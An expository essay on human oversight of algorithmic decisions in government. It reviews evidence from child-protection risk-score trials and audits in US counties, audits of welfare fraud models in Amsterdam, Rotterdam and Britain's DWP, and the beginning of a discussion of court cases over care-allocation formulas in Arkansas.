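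Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it the "oversight fallacy" when officials review results after others have settled the important questions in the design. His main example is an imaginary city whose software sets some of its own goals. That software is far more advanced than a care formula, but his point hardly depends on this. In Nebraska, for example, the supervisor's review covers the scoring but not the thresholds.

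A human signature can hide a computer's influence even where no official system exists. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs. Some described council staff secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the staff may only have wanted help with their writing. But if a chatbot did shape a recommendation about a child, the file would contain a social worker's name and nothing to prompt questions about the chatbot.

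There are good reasons to keep even a weak reviewer. She may catch an absurd result, such as a budget of zero for someone who cannot feed himself, and she gives the family someone to call. If she has some real power, a persistent relative or lawyer can get her to use it. Removing her does not guarantee that managers will take responsibility, and it may leave nobody who can fix an obvious mistake. Australia's aged-care system has been a test of this concern since assessors there lost their power of override. Letting people request a review afterwards is not an adequate substitute, because many will not know that they can, and those who do may go without care while they wait.

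The strongest objection to nominal review is therefore that agencies describe it as something more. An agency whose reviewers have only nine minutes per budget could say so, treat the decision as automated and accept the legal duties that follow. The head of the agency would then have to defend the formula without pointing to a reviewer. Green would go further and require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, give evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval for it. The people who choose the system would then have to answer for it, but they would not learn this way that one man's seizures had got worse since the last assessment. Somebody with the time and power to act on that would still have to visit him.

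## Field trials and audits of risk scores in child protection

The best evidence on how officials use an algorithm's advice comes from child protection. Several American agencies have introduced risk scores in ways that let researchers compare decisions made with and without them. In one county, the software showed staff wrong scores for months.

### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool was the first of its kind in child welfare, and its purpose is "to support, not replace, professional judgment".

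The process starts when a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child. If the report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate regardless of the risk score. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the screener reads the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the risk-scoring tool. The tool uses records about everyone connected with the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records and the children's birth records, but not their race. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts that estimate into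 a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

The score then leads to one of three procedures, although the exact cut-offs have changed over the years:

- If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county investigates by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.
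- If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screener sees a low-risk notice recommending no investigation. She can order one anyway without asking anybody.
- In all other cases she sees the number and makes her own recommendation.

The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, and neither do any caseworkers who take over later, so a high score cannot influence what they find in the home.

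The tool predicts whether officials will remove a child, and only indirectly predicts abuse. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that part because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is a better measure because it requires a court order, but a model trained on past removals will still learn any recurring mistakes the agency made in requesting them.

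Even a high score leaves a lot of doubt. In a similar tool used in Colorado, the top score of 20 corresponds to a 48% chance of removal from home.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested that tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. Their trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers went through new reports and chose which families to investigate. The teams could look up a score for a randomly selected set of households, but not for the rest. Families kept their original assignment if someone reported them again. Using the score was optional, but teams looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, according to their notes.

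Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. Child protection workers do not write these records, so they cannot make themselves look better in them. Among children whose teams could see a score, hospital admissions involving an injury were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% reduction.

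The trial's main measure combines six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six were lower with the score, though none significantly so at the usual 5% level. The difference was clearest among the most badly affected children, with about 20 fewer than expected in the worst 1% of the index, but this comparison was also not registered in advance. The trial gives decent evidence that the score protected some children, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

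The score seems to have helped teams choose better which children to investigate. Surprisingly, teams with the score did not investigate more families than teams without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those the other teams left alone. When they did investigate, the investigator found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% without the score.

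Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation, which the tool does not read. With the score available, the teams' notes somewhat more often mentioned custody, siblings, and whether a problem was new or old. This evidence is suggestive, and the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the same discussion.

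If their explanation is right, a score can affect a family even when the team doesn't follow it, which complicates accountability. A team could investigate a low-scoring child because having the score freed it to notice something in the report, and the file would look like an ordinary human decision. A lawyer who checked only whether the team had followed the score would miss its effect.

### What if the algorithm had decided alone?

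The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because state law requires some investigations regardless of a family's history. Grimon and Mills simulated one instead. They ranked the children in the group without scores by their risk and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the workers investigated. They then had to estimate what would have happened to each child:

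| | Workers investigated | Workers did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would investigate | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume an investigation would have reduced harm, and try different amounts |
| Algorithm would not investigate | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the bottom left cell favors the algorithm, because some of those children presumably needed the visit they got. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm at realistic values for the benefit of an investigation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is too strong for children's health.

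The evidence is stronger on who would be investigated. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, and the simulation showed no sign that this would have made those children safer.

Grimon and Mills also considered a milder change, requiring the county to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children scoring 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 when they could. Workers who saw the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would catch, though this comparison rests on a small group (p = 0.070).

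### Two more counties

A second randomised trial produced different results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had grown.

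In Northampton, the score moved decisions towards the children it ranked highest, which did not happen in Colorado. Whether those children were better off is harder to judge. A drop in new reports is weaker evidence than a drop in injuries, and Grimon and Mills warn that repeat reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare because they depend on who is watching. More removals may be what endangered children needed. But if a score predicts removal and officials respond by removing more high-scoring children, the score will seem more accurate whether or not the removals were justified.

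Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, took advantage of a technical problem in a large county in the western United States, where the software could display the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families and led them to use a less intrusive process for some of the families they did investigate. It did not change decisions about higher-risk families, and its effects faded over time. A trial lasting 14 or 17 months may therefore overstate a score's effect after the novelty wears off.

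Some of these researchers also have a stake in the results. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built the Allegheny tool and later developed the Colorado one. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked with her on the Allegheny tool, co-wrote the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Grimon and Mills describe their trial as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Hospital records and random assignment limit how much this stake can affect the findings, but they do not replace a trial by outside researchers.

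### How workers talk about a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with a score and some without. The researchers, who had no part in developing the tool, found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

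Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment ("sounds about right") but found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away. They suspected the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or a parent's drinking, or they pointed out that it could not account for a new step-parent. One team declined to investigate a neglect report with a score of 19, partly because the boy had some soap to wash with and "eventually made it home from school that day".

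Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did ignore the current report, but others were guesses. Workers assumed the score reflected parents' criminal records, which this tool did not use, and several admitted they didn't know what went into it. An official who rejects a score for a mistaken reason has still exercised judgment, but she would have trouble defending her decision to anyone who knew how the tool worked.

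Risk scores almost never changed a decision in Douglas County, Colorado, which is hard to reconcile with the reduction in injuries that Grimon and Mills found in another Colorado county. Timing may explain part of the difference. Douglas County teams had to make a first assessment before they looked at the score, whereas teams in the other county looked at it after hearing the allegation and before deciding. Green considers the Douglas County order promising, but a worker who has already committed to a judgment may learn less from the score. The difference may also have other causes, because the Douglas County recordings date from soon after the county began using the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

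### When the software showed the wrong score

Some time after launching the Allegheny tool, the county discovered that screeners had been seeing wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for families who had a record, and people's roles in a case sometimes changed after the tool had run. Most scores were close to correct, but some were far too low, and many families who should have triggered the high-risk rule did not.

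Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to check whether screeners noticed wrong scores. They compared the displayed score with the correct one for 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. Screeners investigated a larger share of families whose displayed scores were too low than of families with the same correct score and no error. If they had relied on the displayed score, they would have investigated a smaller share. Those investigations also led to services more often, which suggests that the screeners were right to be worried.

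The fault did not affect families at random, so these families may have had more alarming reports. That weakens any claim about how well screeners correct errors in general, but the finding is still strong evidence that they did not follow the score blindly.

The opposite error is more troubling. In 41 cases the tool wrongly triggered the high-risk rule, so the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners investigated these families more often than comparable families without the notice, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With only 41 cases, neither difference is conclusive. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), concluded that workers resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission. The later version is more cautious and describes a slight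 tendency to defer to the notice. Deferring would make sense for a busy screener, because sending an investigator takes less effort than persuading a supervisor.

Screeners could correct the low scores partly because they still had the family's records and the caller's account, and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would do as well. That question matters more now that the county has used the tool for ten years.

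The fault also qualifies the argument that a computer's decisions are easy to audit because anyone with the rules can rerun them. The researchers could recalculate what each score should have been, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not work out how it would have affected other families. To its credit, the county disclosed the problem and gave outsiders the data. Fogliato and colleagues comment that such faults are common but rarely handled so openly.

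### How often staff disagree

Before Allegheny County adopted the tool, its screeners investigated 65% of the reports that would have triggered the high-risk rule, and afterwards they investigated 77%. The county's default to investigate is strongest for these reports, but screeners still did not investigate almost a quarter of them, so the rule's original name, "mandatory screen-in", was misleading.

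In 2022 the Associated Press reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. This suggests that staff were using their own judgment, although the exact figure depends on what counts as disagreement. For example, a screener who investigates a family with a score of 13 isn't disagreeing with the tool, because it makes no recommendation at that level.

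### Racial disparities

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. Fogliato and colleagues calculated how often screeners ordered an investigation before and after the tool arrived. They also calculated what would have happened if the tool had picked the highest-scoring reports by itself:

| Who decided | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
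|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

They concluded that the tool had not changed the disparity. But Rittenhouse and colleagues, who followed 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, found that a gap of about 11 points between Black and white children narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or roughly half. Their study runs almost two years longer and covers later versions of the tool, which may explain the different result.

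Their method assumes that, without the tool, decisions about Black and white children would have followed parallel trends. The trends before 2016 support this assumption, and for removals the researchers could also compare neglect reports with abuse reports, which the tool does not affect. Something else may still have changed at the same time. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated an updated version and also found that racial differences generally narrowed, but they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of new policies or COVID-19.

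There is less dispute about the tool acting alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, 2022) reran the Carnegie Mellon group's work on corrected data from the county and again found that the tool by itself would have treated Black and white families more unequally than the workers did. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this kind of comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair defence of Allegheny County, but a government considering replacing its screeners would need this comparison.

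A 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised choices in the tool's design but did not measure its effect on decisions. One of these choices was to show only the highest score in a household. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children would have at least one such score, compared with 15% of families with one child. Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to reach the threshold.

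The auditors also objected to using records from jails and mental health services, because people who depend on public services have more of these records and cannot erase them. Therapy that a parent paid for privately would not appear in the county's data. This criticism is compatible with the findings of Rittenhouse and colleagues, because screeners may treat families more equally with the tool than they did before, even though some of its inputs are unfair to poor or disabled parents.

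### What a family can find out

The tool has made screeners more accountable to their managers. Before 2016, the county expected screeners to check a family's history but could not confirm that they did. Now it has a score for nearly every report, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate a high-risk family. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial disparities varied less among screeners after the county adopted the tool.

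Families have gained much less. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that parents and their lawyers could not see the scores. Investigators aren't shown them either. This rule keeps the score from prejudicing the investigation, but it also means that an investigator cannot fully explain to parents why the county chose their family.

Disclosing the score would help only a little. In the Colorado trial, the list of several hundred possible inputs was public, but the designers and the county had agreed to keep secret which ones the model used. A lawyer who obtained a child's score could not have checked it, and the social workers could not have helped her much, because the tool did not explain to them why a score was high or low.

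The score is also only one step in a longer process. When a county removes a child, the parent gets a court hearing, where the judge considers the evidence about the home. If that evidence is strong, the judge has little reason to ask why the county began investigating. Parents whose investigations find nothing never reach a judge, though they are the most likely to have a legitimate complaint about the score.

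The Associated Press reported in 2023 that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminates against disabled people. Such an inquiry can make a county explain itself to the federal government, but it helps a particular family only if it leads to a finding or a settlement. The federal Administration for Children and Families has been more encouraging about these tools. FREOPP, an American think tank, cites the agency's 2026 brief on the opportunities that predictive models offer child welfare agencies.

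In 2026, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit by disabled parents to proceed. The defendants are all human, because a score cannot be sued, but it is still hard to connect the score with the harm. An investigator or caseworker can truthfully say that she never saw the score, and a screener can say that she sent someone to investigate and did not remove a child. The people who chose the inputs and the threshold affected every family, but they are the furthest removed from any one of them. Immunity may protect some officials from paying damages even if the parents prove their case.

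Neither randomised trial measured whether families could get an explanation or have a mistake corrected, so the drop in injuries in Colorado is not evidence against the complaint about secrecy. The secrecy is also no reason to doubt that injuries fell. An agency could publish its model and tell every family its score without changing which children it visits.

The trials are also weak support for removing the worker. In both, workers saw the scores but were free to disagree with them, and in Colorado the benefit apparently came from what workers noticed in the reports, which the tool never read. In training, the Colorado workers discussed a child with no history in the system and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The tool would have had almost no data on this child, but state law required the workers to investigate.

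## Audits of automated benefit systems in use

Benefit agencies rarely run randomised trials like the one in Colorado. Most of the evidence about their systems comes from audits, in which officials, researchers or journalists test software that an agency is using or about to use. Several of the best-documented audits concern software used to detect fraud and mistakes in welfare claims. The same audit methods would work on a formula that sets hours of care, although catching fraud is not itself a paternalistic decision.

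### What an auditor can test

An auditor can rerun a formula on an old case, and can also change one fact while keeping the rest the same. Suppose a care formula gives a woman 30 hours a week, and the auditor changes one answer so that she needs full help with eating instead of some help. If her hours fall to 26, the auditor can tell that the formula has a fault without meeting her. Nobody can run either test on a caseworker's past decisions, so researchers have to give officials invented cases instead, as in the Dutch experiment that changed a teacher's surname.

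These two tests suit eligibility formulas. An auditor could write a second program from the state's rules, run every recipient's recorded answers through both programs, and examine the cases where the results differ. In Arkansas this would probably have exposed the miscoding of cerebral palsy before anyone complained. It would not have shown whether the assessor had recorded the right answers.

Risk scores need a further test because some predictions will be wrong even when the program runs perfectly. To find out whom those errors affect, the auditor has to compare the score's flags with investigators' conclusions separately for each group of people. Changing one input is not enough, because a model that isn't given nationality can still treat foreigners differently if it uses facts that tend to go with being foreign.

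Amsterdam's first model for picking out welfare applications to investigate is a good example. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. For 1,000 applicants in each group, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
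| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The *false-positive rate*, in the second-to-last row, is the chance that the model flags someone who should have been left alone. This rate was much higher for non-Dutch applicants, but among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch ones. So the model was biased against non-Dutch or Dutch applicants, depending on the measure.

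Better software could still wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. In these figures, 60% of non-Dutch applications merited investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. Suppose a new model found half of the applications that merited investigation in each group, and its flags were equally reliable, with 40% wrong in each group. It would wrongly flag 157 of the 530 Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, or 30%, and 199 of the 403 such non-Dutch applicants, or 49%.

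Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Caseworkers also distribute these investigations in some way, but their offices seldom record how.

### Amsterdam's abandoned pilot

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023, while the city was still developing the model. Amsterdam complied at once, whereas in other investigations the journalists had fought for over a year for such material. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, though the results largely matched its internal reports.

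The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. The model scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, not including gender or ethnic background. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, call them to a meeting or visit their home.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on the previous year's applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then retrained the model on reweighted past cases. Among applications that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for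 the remaining applications.

This nearly removed the gap the city cared about, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. The model already flagged full-time parents wrongly more often than other people, and this put them at a greater disadvantage.

The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and foreign nationals apparently less often than Dutch nationals. The first model would therefore have replaced one set of biases with another. An auditor could have shown that the model was unfair without this comparison, but would have needed it to show that the model was worse than the caseworkers.

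Amsterdam piloted the retrained model on real applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's public register. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, but they were hardly any more likely to find a problem.

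The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases used to train it had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error, and a few months of applications may not be enough for a stable comparison between groups. The model had also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with.

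City officials shelved the project in November 2023, based on their own tests and goals they had set beforehand. The journalists' outside audit was not published until June 2025, too late to stop the system, but it let everyone else check the officials' reasons.

Although this city was unusually open, it could not recreate the split between the cases used to train the model and those used to test it, and its new figures for the retrained model differed slightly from those in its bias report. A formula's results can be reproduced only if someone has kept the right version of the code and data.

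### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to the website *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information law to obtain the model, its code and its training data. Outsiders could therefore test the model without the city's help.

The scores appeared to depend on gender and language skills, which can stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the system ranked recipients partly on their clothing and targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

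The journalists' audit came after the city had used the scores for years, and its effect is unclear. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023, after the journalists' report. If the city had already stopped using the scores in 2021, the report could at most have ended any plan to bring them back. Either way, the report came too late to help the people the city had already investigated.

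Outsiders can do much less when an agency or its contractor refuses to help. While studying the fraud controls of Denmark's benefits agency, Amnesty International asked the contractor NNIT about its agreement with the agency. NNIT cited confidentiality and provided no further information, according to an account that GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published.

### A British department that audits itself

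Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan that supports a new claimant until the first payment. Requests that the model scores as risky go to an official, who decides whether to pay. She does not see the score, and she also gets some requests from a random control group, so she cannot tell which ones the model flagged. This is a sensible way to keep the score from influencing her.

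DWP analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 but did not publish the results. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained them under freedom of information law. The results showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

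DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) was the first result. It compares how often the model referred different groups to an official and how often a referral was correct, meaning that the official refused the advance. A value of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group:

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
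| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. The model passed this test for young people, because it referred them more often and was right about them more often. It failed for people over 45 and for non-UK nationals.

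The British figures look worse by Amsterdam's measure, which is how often people are referred and then cleared. The British model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those referrals were wrong, so the older group was at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred. For non-UK nationals, the ratio was about 2.3 or higher. Amsterdam retrained its model because of a ratio below two. However, a wrong referral does less harm in Britain, where the typical delay was one day.

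DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. In July 2026 the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

By DWP's count, age is the only legally protected characteristic it measured. That count leaves out nationality, although the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. The 2024 analysis had counted nationality, disability and marital status as protected characteristics. The 2025 assessment correctly points out that someone can report an illness without being disabled in law. Claimants may skip the questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, and among those the model rated high-risk, the response rate fell below the 70% the department requires to use the data. The department therefore has no figures on disability, ethnicity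 or sex. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department could survey a few thousand referred claimants to get at least an estimate.

### What other forums got out of the department

DWP had defended the model partly by saying that it contributed to more than halving fraud on advances. After MPs questioned the department at a hearing in December 2025, its most senior official wrote to the committee's chair that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 refusals a year, in a system that paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Schofield added that DWP's controls as a whole prevented far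 more fraud.

The department also filed an official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, later that month. It withheld 17 entries, including most of those about data, saying fraudsters could use them. Some secrecy is reasonable for a fraud check, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that nobody can challenge these omissions the way they could a refused freedom of information request.

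Another watchdog, the IMA, protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain and looked into whether the model disadvantaged them. DWP showed it classified information that it could not publish, partly during a site visit. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, that the IMA was satisfied EU citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage, and that it will take no further action. The absence of nationality from the risk factors is weak evidence that EU citizens were not disadvantaged, because Amsterdam's model left out ethnic background and still wrongly flagged far more foreigners. DWP's own figures show that its model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The IMA may have seen data that explain this, but the public cannot check.

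In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's answer that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The minister gave none of the figures. The answer may be accurate, since the advances model refers a loan request to an official who reviews it, but it gave Spencer no information about that model, which DWP had been using for five years.

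IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount. According to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), millions of people will go through one in the coming years.

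*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) provides a baseline for auditing this test. In 2024–25, reviewers found that 20% of the claims they checked were wrong, where DWP had expected 24%. Four out of five people reviewed were therefore being paid correctly. If a model raised the share of wrong claims among those checked to 30%, reviewers could find 200 of them by checking 667 people instead of 1,000. That would benefit claimants, provided the model did not concentrate the remaining needless reviews on a few groups. It might do so, because DWP's analyses of other pilot tools also found disparities, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

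### Whether audits leave the policy alone

An auditor can measure a model's error rates without asking why the government is so keen to investigate poor people. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, argues that critics often blame AI for problems that come from much older suspicions about welfare recipients. In the mid-2000s, for example, Dutch authorities looked for fraud by comparing a household's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. An auditor might have found that check equally accurate for every nationality without settling whether the state should monitor people's water use.

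Fair error rates can make a harsh policy easier to defend. If Amsterdam's pilot had met all its goals, the city could have cited the audit whenever anyone objected to home visits.

A policy is easier to see when it is written into a model. Rotterdam's caseworkers may always have judged people by their clothes without anyone being able to prove it, but when clothing appears as an input to a risk score, a city councillor can ask who put it there. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who examined the model's categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before the city used it. This kind of audit doesn't require error rates and can take place before the system harms anyone.

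A table in an eligibility formula that lists the hours of care for each group of disabled people shows how much help the state considers enough, and legislators can debate that amount. The case for secrecy is weaker for these formulas than for fraud checks, although some applicants might exaggerate their needs if they knew which answers counted most.

Publication exposes only part of an agency's policy, because it shows what the agency decided to measure but not the systems it never built. Someone auditing a fraud model, for example, will not discover that the agency made no comparable effort to find people who are entitled to help but have not claimed it.

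### When somebody acts on an audit

Amsterdam's officials had said in advance what the model was supposed to achieve, so they could tell when it had failed. DWP's assessment includes no result that would make the department switch its model off. When its two measures disagree, the department may explore the difference, decide that it is reasonable or retrain the model. An agency that writes its own test and decides the consequences of failing it is not accountable in Bovens's sense, even if it publishes every figure.

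In Britain, the Public Law Project's request and the committee's criticism led DWP to publish its analysis, and MPs obtained the savings figure by asking questions. None of them could order the department to change the model. Publicity alone has had mixed results elsewhere too. In Allegheny County, screeners still use the risk tool whose design civil liberties auditors criticised in 2023.

*Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a set of recommendations from the AUTO-WELF research project in eight European countries, proposes an "Algorithm Ombudsman" in each EU member state and a public register of all automated welfare systems, including simple formulas that the EU's AI Act does not cover. A permanent ombudsman could examine complaints from many offices together, and its work would not depend on a newsroom being able to spend a year on an investigation.

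It would also need a way to identify the people counted in the error rate. Lighthouse Reports received only totals from Amsterdam, so its journalists could not tell any applicant that the model had wrongly flagged her. In Britain, someone who is refused an advance can appeal in the usual way, but DWP has no separate procedure for cases the model flagged. The official who refused the advance does not know whether the model was involved, so the claimant cannot find out by asking.

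## What courts have decided when a formula replaced a caseworker

A court can order an agency to stop using a formula, which Amsterdam's journalists and Britain's MPs could not do. It can also make officials answer questions under oath. In Arkansas, people whose care an algorithm had cut sued the state, and the lawsuit led officials to admit that they did not understand the algorithm.

The cases closest to guardianship come from Arkansas and Idaho, which used formulas to set how much care disabled people received. Courts have also dealt with automated checks for a poverty grant in South Africa and a system Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud.

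### Arkansas: too little public notice

Seven people with severe physical disabilities sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in early 2017, after the state stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care each person received. The new system, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), allotted the same number of hours to everyone in the same group.

Sorting people into groups makes their hours change in jumps. Suppose one group gets 30 hours of care a week and the next gets 38. A woman can lose eight hours because a single answer moves her into the lower group, but if her health gets much worse and she stays in the same group, she gains none. A nurse could have chosen a number in between, such as 34.

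One of the seven, Michael Yarra, was injured in a car accident. He has had a leg amputated, uses a wheelchair, and has nerve damage and chronic infections. The department cut his hours from 42 to 33, according to the court opinion on cite.case.law. The seven said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* on Justia.

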